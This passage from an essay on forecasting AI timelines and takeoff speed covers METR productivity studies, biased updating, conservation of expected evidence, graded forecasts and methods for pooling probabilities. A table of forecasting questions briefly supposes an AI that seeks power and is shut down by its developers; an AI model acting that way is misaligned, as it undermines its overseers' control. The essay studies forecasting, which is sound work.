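METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in early 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result ruled out zero effect. METR thought both figures underestimated the time saved, because some programmers wouldn't take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing. The first trial tested early-2025 tools on programmers who already knew their code very well, so it doesn't show that people overestimate AI's help by a similar amount everywhere.

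Tadepalli gives an example of how an honest report can mislead. Writing a review of METR's assessment took eight hours with AI and would have taken about a working week without it, a fivefold speed-up. But the task was unusually well suited to AI, and someone surveyed that week might report a fivefold speed-up for all their work. Tadepalli also suspects that asking for multiples inflates the answers, because a person who readily says "12x" might hesitate to claim a 1,100% increase in productivity. This could partly explain why staff polls at Anthropic gave far higher figures than Tadepalli infers from a survey at OpenAI.

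Staff surveys can also make AI look less useful than it is. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument, based partly on a survey of its own staff, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Since a "no" supported the claim that the model couldn't automate research, this mistake favoured later timelines. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

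Self-reports may be more useful for tracking change over time. If staff always exaggerate by the same factor, a rise in their answers still reflects a real rise in how much AI helps. Nobody has checked whether the exaggeration stays constant, and it might well grow as colleagues share stories of spectacular successes.

### Asymmetric updating

A forecaster who reacts fully to evidence for fast progress but only partly to evidence against it will end up with dates that are too early, even if the evidence is balanced. Suppose news arrives in pairs, one item with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of an early date and the other with a ratio of 1/3. Each pair should cancel out. If the forecaster gives the second item only half its weight on a logarithmic scale, its ratio becomes about 0.58, and each pair multiplies the odds by about 1.73. After five pairs, a forecaster who started with a 20% probability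 of an early date will have reached about 80%.

Tadepalli called people's reactions to METR's assessment "suspiciously asymmetric". Some had posted that the results made them feel physically ill. Other news that November, including the data from OpenAI and Google that Naam used, pointed towards slower progress. Tadepalli added that Google DeepMind, which many had stopped regarding as a leading laboratory, caught up on public benchmarks with its Gemini 4 models. If internal AI was speeding up Anthropic and OpenAI so much, a competitor with weaker internal models should have found it very difficult to catch up.

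An uneven reaction is a bias only if the evidence was equally strong in both directions, and there are reasons to think it wasn't. METR had seen confidential material from inside Anthropic, while Gemini's scores are weak evidence about other companies' unreleased models. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind is probably still behind there. But part of METR's evidence, the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, may have an ordinary explanation. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist suggests that it came from the same large-scale reinforcement learning that had sped up OpenAI's progress a year earlier. The more plausible this is, the weaker the acceleration is as evidence that AI is doing the research.

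*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) shows that a careful forecaster can update by different amounts on different questions after reading the same report. Davidson updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, because AI was both better at it and improving faster than he had realised. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Progress had roughly doubled in speed without such a shortage, which ruled out only the most pessimistic views about that bottleneck.

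Some people make the opposite mistake, dismissing every surprising AI result as hype while treating each disappointing one as confirmation. Nobody has measured which mistake is more common. Tadepalli's complaint rests on posts that people chose to write, and a post about feeling ill doesn't show how far its writer's probability moved. To test the complaint, researchers would need forecasters' probabilities from before and after each piece of news, along with how strong each forecaster considered the news before knowing which way it pointed.

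## Steady drift in forecasts and what it shows

People who take in new evidence too slowly tend to revise their forecasts repeatedly in the same direction. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, quotes a Facebook post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". Predictable drift, a run of updates in a direction the forecaster could have foreseen, is sometimes a mistake, but a careful forecaster will also make long runs of updates in one direction on many ordinary questions.

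### What forecasters can expect to believe later

Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. Then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The right side averages the probabilities the forecaster might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. The expected future probability therefore equals the present one. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gave the rule its name. A forecaster who expects, on average, to be more confident next year should raise their confidence now.

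The rule requires expected changes to average zero, but rises and falls need not be equally likely. In an example from Lewis, a forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. The next piece of news has a two-thirds chance of being good for Macron, which would raise the forecast to 63%, and a one-third chance of being bad, which would lower it to 54%. The average is still 60%, but the forecaster should expect frequent small rises and occasional larger falls. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance should likewise expect that figure to fall more often than it rises. Repeated rises from a low starting point are therefore more suspicious than repeated falls.

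Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, applied the rule to people who become much more worried about a catastrophe from misaligned AI whenever a better model comes out. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their probability today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Carlsmith worries that people rely on gut feelings that don't account for AI models they haven't seen, so they give a probability of 10% and then jump to 50% when the model arrives. He asks them to adopt now the views they expect to hold later.

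Carlsmith had made this mistake himself. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. These figures imply a risk of under 8% if such AI is built. He realised he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant if he were actually looking at such a system, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

The chance of a large rise in a forecast is also limited. If a forecaster's probability is p now, the average of the values they expect it to take later should also be p. A chance c of reaching x times p contributes c × x × p to that average, so c can't exceed 1/x. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance should therefore see at most a 25% chance of ever raising that to 20%. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay used similar reasoning to argue that someone at 20% should see less than a 0.5% chance of moving up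 to 30% and back ten times.

Some people can rationally expect to become more worried about something they think won't happen. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. There is an 80% chance that the passengers will see no sign, which would raise the risk to 10%. A forecaster who expects an Automated Coder soon, and gives a small chance that a very fast takeoff will follow, is in the same position. But the likely rise is only two points, which wouldn't justify a jump to 50%.

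Carlsmith adds that people should defer to their future selves only if those selves will judge better. Someone with a phobia of flying, for example, shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash because they know they will panic on board. He also cautions that if an old estimate was wrong, it is better to abandon it at once than to move slowly to look consistent.

### Testing a series of forecasts

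Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned the rule into a statistical test that works even when nobody knows what evidence the forecaster saw. It compares two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a single change from p to q,

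movement − reduction in uncertainty = (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

For a rational forecaster, the average q equals p, so the right side averages zero and expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. If the question eventually resolves, the final uncertainty is zero, so the expected total movement is the initial p(1 − p).

Suppose a forecaster's probability that an Automated Coder arrives before some date goes from 20% to 30% to 50%. The movement, or sum of squared changes, is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), rises from 0.16 to 0.25, so the reduction in uncertainty is −0.09. Movement and uncertainty reduction should be equal on average for a Bayesian, but here movement is 0.14 higher, and both changes were upward.

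This proves little, because the two quantities are equal only on average across all possible outcomes. Suppose the early date is possible only if AI clears two hurdles. AI has a one-third chance of failing the first and, if it passes, a 40% chance of failing the second.

| Series of probabilities | Chance | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 0% | 33% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 20%, 30%, 0% | 27% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
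| 20%, 30%, 50% | 40% | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Average | | 0.06 | 0.06 |

This forecaster makes no mistakes and still produces the suspicious series 40% of the time.

A single series of forecasts can discredit a forecaster only if it swings wildly. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement as the sum of squared changes in a forecast, and show that a rational forecaster's total movement reaches twenty times the initial uncertainty at most 5% of the time. For a forecast that starts at 20%, the initial uncertainty is 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8), so the threshold is 3.2. A tighter version of their bound lowers it to about 2.2, which a forecast would reach only after about 55 jumps of twenty points.

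Steady drift is even harder to detect. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. Every quiet day raises his chances slightly, and if he wins, the sum of the squared changes is close to zero. The observer has updated in the same direction every day and made no error. The test also detects no error in changes that start at exactly 50%, where 2p − 1 is zero. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests better detect drift towards one answer. A simple one is to average the signed changes over many unrelated questions and check whether the result is far from zero.

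With enough data, the movement test does reveal errors. In a 2019 version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. These forecasters changed their minds too much, which is the opposite of what critics accuse AI forecasters of doing. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. The same forecaster might therefore make both errors, reading too much into each new model and too little into a lasting change in the trend.

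### Why median dates recede

The rule holds only for probabilities and averages, though people often apply it to median dates. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives in 2032 and a 20% chance that it arrives in 2080, and is about to learn which. The median is now 2032. After the news, there is an 80% chance that it will still be 2032 and a 20% chance that it will be 2080, for an average of about 2042. The forecaster can expect the median to move almost ten years later on average, but has no reason to move it now.

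The mean date does follow the rule. It starts at about 2042, then moves ten years earlier four times out of five and 38 years later the rest of the time. Lewis points out that skewed distributions commonly behave this way, because most news moves the mean towards the most likely value. Many AI timelines have a long tail of late dates, so their means should usually move gradually earlier as evidence comes in.

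The passage of time has the opposite effect. Suppose AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year. The median wait is then

ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 = 13.5 years

After each year without AGI, the median wait is still 13.5 years, so the median date moves a year later even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

The probability of AGI by a fixed deadline falls at the same time. For a deadline ten years away, it falls from 40% to 37% after one year without AGI. The rule still holds, since 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 37% is 40%. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* (2022) gives a general formula for a constant yearly chance. If s is today's chance that the event won't happen before the deadline, that chance becomes s^f when a fraction f of the time remains and the event hasn't happened. With s = 60% and half the decade left, s^f is 77%, so the chance that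 AGI still arrives in time is 23%.

A median that moves later is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster was wrong. If the median stays at the same date, the forecaster must have raised the yearly chance. In this example, keeping the original date after five years would mean raising it from 5% to about 8%. A median that moves earlier needs even more explanation, because time alone can only push it later.

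Individual forecasters have revised their timelines in both directions. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier five times in a row up to April 2025, then later twice that year. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks named people, which avoids the shifts that changes in membership can cause in a group's forecast.

### Scored forecasts

Comparing forecasts with outcomes gives better evidence of bias than drift does. In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI researchers had done somewhat better. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

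| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
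| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster was further off. But forecasters didn't underestimate everything. Most had correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high.

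Ajeya Cotra's error became clear even faster. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published on 5 March, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, compared with five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% range for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time.

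This error probably came from too narrow a range in Cotra's January forecast. If the forecast was roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), it gave about a 1% chance to more than 100 hours. A forecaster should expect to raise a 1% probability above 50% at most one time in fifty, and one good model with such a noisy score doesn't seem like evidence that rare. Slow updating wasn't the problem, since Cotra changed her forecast within seven weeks.

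*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. By their main measure, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they revised to about 75% in July 2026. At those rates, a year of the scenario takes about 18 or 16 months. The 65% figure is an average over categories of predictions, and averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% from the start.

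The direction of the errors varied by subject. The scenario predicted that by mid-2025 AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The revenue gap had widened by September 2026, when Todd puts Anthropic's revenue at around $65 billion, against $38 billion for the scenario's largest company. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents to a separate survey also expected too high a score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 and underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

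*AI 2027* uses earlier dates in its scenario than its authors' median forecasts, so progress falling behind the scenario doesn't mean that those medians were too early. Todd still counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

### Slow forecasters or correlated questions

The forecasts may have been low because people react too little to evidence of fast progress, or because a few related questions happened to resolve in the same direction. Todd's account of his own errors partly supports the second explanation. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. Several of his forecasts were therefore too low when the fast trend continued, and the same forecasts would have been too high if progress had slowed.

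When forecasts depend on the same trend, their errors are correlated, which weakens the evidence of bias, just as it does when forecasters copy one another. Suppose progress exceeds a biased person's forecast 80% of the time and an unbiased person's 50% of the time. If progress exceeds all five of someone's forecasts, the likelihood ratio in favour of bias is (0.8/0.5)^5, or about 10, if the questions are independent, but only 1.6 if all five depend on a single trend.

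The true figure is probably in between, since forecasters also underestimated AI before 2024. In 2022, Lifland and Cotra both moved their dates earlier after AI beat expectations on benchmarks, before the trend that misled Todd had begun. Todd also identified a mistake that would make forecasts too low whenever scores start near zero. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as similar to one from 10% to 12%, when a rise from 10% to 20% is the better comparison. By his account, his forecasts improved once he corrected this and gave more weight to the faster trend.

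Even a real bias towards low forecasts wouldn't show that people update too slowly. A first forecast can also be too low because the forecaster started with the wrong view. Lewis explains that when people update too slowly, their first forecasts over many questions are well calibrated, but their later ones become more and more underconfident. Todd's comparison can't reveal this pattern because it mostly uses one forecast per question. Lewis guesses that weaker forecasters more often have the opposite faults, overconfidence and overreaction to recent news.

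People who expected fast progress all along can also take too much credit when others move towards them. Lewis imagines a crowd that gives ten events a 90% chance each, and a forecaster who gives each of them 99%. Nine happen, so the crowd moves towards the forecaster nine times out of ten. Yet the crowd was perfectly calibrated and has a better Brier score (0.180 against 0.196), a measure of squared error on which lower is better.

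The record justifies expecting somewhat higher benchmark scores than forecasters typically predict, and assigning more probability to very high scores. It doesn't justify raising forecasts of AI's effect on the economy, which were about right. None of these questions tested forecasts of takeoff speed.

### Whether the November updates were overdue

When many forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026, Mowshowitz agreed with the direction but wrote that they seemed to be "fixing their failure to update previously". He thought they should have made many of these changes months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their internal work was going. He also worried that some people were now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

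We can check the first charge using conservation of expected evidence. Suppose a forecaster's probability of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027 rose from 30% to 45% after METR's assessment. If the forecaster had been 80% sure that the assessment would find what it did, the earlier figure should have been at least 0.8 × 45% = 36%. In that case, 30% was too low and Mowshowitz is right.

The earlier 30% could have been reasonable if the forecaster had thought there was an even chance that the companies were exaggerating and that METR would say so. It would be the average of 45% if METR confirmed the speed-up and 15% if it didn't. Moving from 30% to 45% is consistent with the rule only if the forecaster had given that confirmation at most a two-thirds chance. Without a record of what people expected METR to find, the size of their updates can't show whether they were late.

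## Methods for updating on little evidence

Forecasters can prevent arguments about late updates by recording what they expect before a result appears. For each hypothesis, they write down how probable each possible result would be, then use Bayes' rule to work out what they would believe after seeing it. When the result arrives, they look up the belief they calculated for it. Without this record, they can easily decide afterwards that a favourite hypothesis had predicted the result.

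### Stating likelihoods in advance

In a 2023 discussion of takeoff speed, Paul Christiano complained that believers in a fast takeoff had not said how much AI would earn before growth became explosive, only that it would be less than the tens of trillions of dollars a year expected in a slow takeoff. He therefore supposed that a fast takeoff could begin at any revenue between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with equal probability for each factor of ten. AI revenue was already about $1 billion, past two of the six factors of ten. The chance of getting that far without an explosion was two-thirds under fast takeoff and almost certain under slow takeoff, so the likelihood ratio was 3/2 in favour of slow takeoff.

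An opponent of Christiano's replied that belief in a fast takeoff implied nothing about revenue from today's AI, just as conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must also expect AI before the takeoff not to transform the economy, so some level of revenue has to count against the view. Until its supporters name that level, nobody can tell how revenue figures should change confidence in the view.

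The choice matters more now that OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $100 billion a year. Under Christiano's assumption, the ratio in favour of slow takeoff has reached 3, so a forecaster who started with even odds should now give slow takeoff 75%. If the range starts at $1 billion, a level of revenue the opponent thought anyone could have predicted from the size of the translation industry alone, the ratio is only 2 and the forecast should be 67%. If a fast takeoff always begins between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, the ratio is still 1 and the forecast should stay at 50%.

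Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky did state their predictions on another question. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in early 2022, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. If we treat these figures as exact, a gold medal would produce a likelihood ratio of 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, while failure would produce a ratio of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour.

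Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his other forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%. His probability of a "hard", or very fast, takeoff would rise from 30% to 50%, because success would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on smooth scaling. Conservation of expected evidence then determines what he should have believed if AI had failed:

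(0.30 − 0.08 × 0.50) / 0.92 = 28%

The OpenAI model that reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 followed the contestants' rules, taking two four-and-a-half-hour exams without tools, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). The wording of the bet still caused confusion because the two men had sometimes said "by the end of 2025" and sometimes "before the 2025 Olympiad". Christiano explained on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, that he had meant an AI built before the contest. A comment on the original post reports that the market resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

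The result was weak evidence about the deeper disagreement. Christiano had warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, where there was little investment and almost no trend to extrapolate. One commenter would have shifted weight towards Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.05 rather than 2, because neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano agreed that not updating much would be reasonable. The two had looked for bets closer to takeoff, such as whether world output would double within four years before the world ended. But someone who expects a sudden takeoff cannot win that bet until just before the takeoff happens.

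Recorded likelihoods also go out of date. AI reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, which must have made gold in 2025 look more likely. If the silver result raised Christiano's probability of gold to 50%, his probability of a hard takeoff should already have been about 39% before the gold medal, which should then have added only 11 points.

### Choosing questions that would change a forecast

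A forecaster who can follow only a few questions should pick the ones whose answers would matter most. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute report, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find them. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each interviewee named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate, usually one for each of several dates. These events form a tree in which every branch has its own probability of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues turned the events into 75 precise questions and asked forecasters how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

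They then calculated each question's value of information, the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer should remove on average. Let U be the outcome of interest and c the event in the question. With uncertainty measured as entropy, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), the share is

1 − [P(c) × H(P(U | c)) + P(not c) × H(P(U | not c))] / H(P(U))

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a takeoff in under a year. One question is equally likely to be answered yes or no. A yes would raise the forecast to 40% and a no would lower it to 20%, so learning the answer removes about 4% of the uncertainty on average. Another question has a 1% chance of a yes, which would raise the forecast to 90%. Learning that answer removes only 1.3% on average, because it will almost certainly be no and the forecast will hardly change.

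Eight superforecasters who doubted that AI would cause extinction rated the most promising questions, and eleven experts worried about extinction each rated a random selection. The table gives the average share of uncertainty removed.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, does AI keep many people from their money, voting, travel or the internet? | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Does revenue from deep learning double every two years until 2030? | 1.7% | 0.6% |
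| By 2050, do developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power? | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Is there still no aligned AGI by 2070? | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| Does AI match human intelligence by 2040? | 0.1% | 4.2% |

For the superforecasters, interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites. But the experts ranked the last popular question in the table, which comes from Metaculus, third out of thirteen.

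The rankings are fragile. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant, and the question about money and voting scored high mostly because one superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. People may also misjudge how they will react. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction, a bigger change than the group's average prediction for all but two of the questions.

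A question that is useful to one person may be useless to another. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes the institute's 2023 attempt at persuasion, which found that sceptics would learn most from demonstrations of harmful AI and that worried participants would learn most from progress in alignment research. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* notes that people who disagree often think about the world in different terms, so a shared list of questions can miss the source of their disagreement. The scores in the table are for extinction, so someone interested in takeoff would have to repeat the exercise with takeoff speed as the outcome.

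### Testing curves on data they haven't seen

When the evidence is a trend, the hypotheses are curves, and a flexible curve can fit past data well but still predict poorly. Suppose a benchmark score goes from 10 to 20 to 32. A curve with constant acceleration passes through all three points and predicts 46 next. The best straight line misses each point slightly and predicts about 43. If the next score is 43, the line predicted better.

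Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used this kind of test on four measures of AI progress: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combined mathematics index and the programming test WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to the early data, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date, and measured each curve's error in predicting the next six months. It then repeated the test, adding one observation to the early data each time, until the data ran out.

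Progress had clearly sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves fit almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact growth rate. On WeirdML a single line predicted best, but that series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures mainly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and companies can easily train models to do better.

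This is good evidence that progress sped up once, but it is harder to tell whether it is still speeding up. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed METR's newer results, most of which come after the change, and found that four curves fitted about equally well. AI reaches a time horizon of 125 years in mid-2032 with steady exponential growth, at the end of 2029 with constant acceleration, and almost never with a curve that levels off. The analysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite on some date, and the data didn't change the prior for that date. Including results back to 2019, as a METR researcher suggested, didn't change the conclusion.

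More elaborate statistics can't make up for noisy measurements. *How to game the METR plot* reports that METR's time horizon estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, which equals about 14 months of progress if time horizons double every four months. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the results for recent models by up to 20% and those for older models by less, which changes the slope of the trend as well as its level. A statistician who works with METR said that only about five out of thirty of the longest tasks have a measured human time, and the rest have estimates.

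A six-month test also provides little evidence about a forecast for 2032. Curves that match over six months can be years apart by then, so the choice between them still depends mostly on the prior.

### Filtering simulated futures

Forecasters who have a simulation model can update it without writing down a likelihood for every hypothesis. They draw the uncertain inputs at random, run the model thousands of times and throw away every run that doesn't match what has happened. The remaining runs give the new forecast. The AI Futures Project did something similar when it examined takeoff speed using only the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027.

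Suppose 2,500 of 10,000 runs produce an Automated Coder by the end of 2028, so the model's forecast is 25%. Then a company reports how much its research has sped up. 400 runs have a similar speed-up at the time of the report, and 180 of them produce an Automated Coder by the end of 2028. The new forecast is 180/400, or 45%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because the speed-up appears in 7.2% of the runs with an Automated Coder by that deadline and 2.9% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5.

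The method becomes unreliable when few runs match the evidence. If the forecaster requires a closer match and keeps only 20 runs, nine of which have an early Automated Coder, the forecast is still 45%, but the model's true probability could easily be anywhere from 26% to 66%. Running the model a million times would leave about 2,000 matches and remove most of this noise.

When an observation is very unlikely under the model, the runs that match it tend to combine several extreme inputs, such as very fast algorithmic progress and very little need for experiments. The modeller probably chose the input ranges with ordinary cases in mind, and may never have checked how the model behaves at the extremes. Running the model more times doesn't fix this. Reading a few of the matching runs in full is a useful check on whether they describe a believable history.

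Runs shouldn't have to match a measurement more closely than its uncertainty allows. If the true time horizon could be anywhere from two to twenty hours, keeping only the runs within an hour of the published figure discards many that are consistent with the evidence. It is better to keep every run and weight each by the probability that it would produce the measured result. The runs should also be compared with all relevant developments. Matching them to a dramatic speed-up inside one company while ignoring slow growth elsewhere would bring back the asymmetric updating described earlier.

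### Allowing for a wrong model

The share of runs that survive is also the probability that the model gave to the observation. In the example it was 400 out of 10,000, or 4%. Suppose the forecaster had 90% confidence in the model, and the rival models gave the same observation a 25% chance. Confidence in the model should then fall to

0.9 × 0.04 / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.25) = 59%

A second surprise of the same size would reduce it to 19%.

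This can greatly reduce an update. The filtered model now gives a 45% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028. If the rival models give 15% both before and after the observation, the forecaster's overall probability was 24% to begin with. It should rise to

0.59 × 45% + 0.41 × 15% = 33%

The observation makes an early date more likely if the model is right, but it also makes the model less likely to be right. Someone who forgot to reduce their confidence in the model would get 42%, an update about twice as large as the correct one.

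The 4% is informative only when compared with the rivals' 25%. A stricter standard for matching might have kept only 0.2% of the runs, but it would probably have lowered the rivals' figure by a similar factor. The comparison is therefore valid only if both figures use the same standard.

The weak point is the probability that rival models assign to the surprise, since "some other model is right" doesn't predict anything definite. If that probability were 10% instead of 25%, confidence in the main model would fall only to 78%, and if it were 60%, confidence would fall to 38%. Building one or two crude alternatives, such as a straight extrapolation of the time-horizon trend, at least replaces part of the guess with a calculation. It also helps to choose the starting confidence before seeing the surprise, because afterwards people who like the new forecast will be tempted to say they always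 trusted the model.

### Combining several forecasts

Suppose three forecasters give a 2%, a 20% and a 60% chance of a takeoff in under a year. The mean of the probabilities is 27%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the three odds together and takes the cube root:

∛(0.0204 × 0.25 × 1.5) = 0.197

These odds correspond to a probability of 16%. The two methods differ mostly in how they treat extreme forecasts. If the lowest forecast were 0.02% instead of 2%, the mean would barely move, but the geometric mean would fall to 4%.

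*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging forecasters' probabilities. If one of the forecasters is using the right model and nobody knows which, the mean is exactly right. It also keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose an event must happen in one of three periods, and each of three forecasters gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of their odds gives each period 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, while the mean of their probabilities gives each a third.

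Commenters on the post replied that the geometric mean had been more accurate on yes-or-no Metaculus questions. One also simulated experts who watch the same stream of evidence but stop at different times. The geometric mean was also more accurate in the simulation, since more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had seen more evidence.

The geometric mean is also easier to update. If every forecaster assigns new evidence a likelihood ratio of 3, the pooled forecast rises from 16% to 37%, whether they update before or after pooling. With the arithmetic mean, the result is 53% if they pool first and 43% if they update first. If exactly one forecaster has the right model, 53% is correct, because the evidence also makes the higher forecasts more credible. Averaging the updated forecasts leaves out that effect.

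Neither method accounts for how much evidence the forecasters share. Both always give an answer between the lowest and highest forecasts, which can be wrong when people know different things. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence and both end at 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the event, so their combined evidence is 9 to 1 against, and the right answer is 10%. If they had both started at 10% and risen to 25%, the right answer would be 50%.

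Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, showed that the best amount by which to push an average towards 0 or 1 depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. A simple formula shows the effect. Divide each forecaster's odds by the odds they all started from to get the likelihood ratios R₁, R₂ and R₃. If the errors in their evidence are normally distributed and equally large, and each pair has correlation ρ, then

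pooled odds = starting odds × (R₁R₂R₃)^(1/(1 + 2ρ))

For forecasts of 2%, 20% and 60%, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Everyone started at 5% | Everyone started at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 15% |
| 0 | 73% | 11% |

When the correlation is 1, the formula reduces to the geometric mean and the starting point doesn't matter. When the evidence is independent, the starting point matters a great deal. Forecasts of 20% and 60% both reflect evidence for a fast takeoff if the forecasters started at 5%, but only the 60% forecast does if they started at 20%. Published forecasts rarely include a starting point, so the same three forecasts could combine to anything from 11% to 73%.

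Both methods also count copied estimates as if they were new. If two more people adopt the 60% forecast, the mean rises from 27% to 40% and the geometric mean from 16% to 31%.

Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also concludes that the right way to combine forecasts depends on the setting. For takeoff, the arithmetic mean is a sensible choice when the forecasts come from rival models, such as one in which chips limit research and one in which they don't. The geometric mean suits forecasts from people who have all weighed the same public evidence. If some of them have private evidence, asking for their likelihood ratios is much better than pooling their final probabilities.

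### Reporting how fragile a probability is

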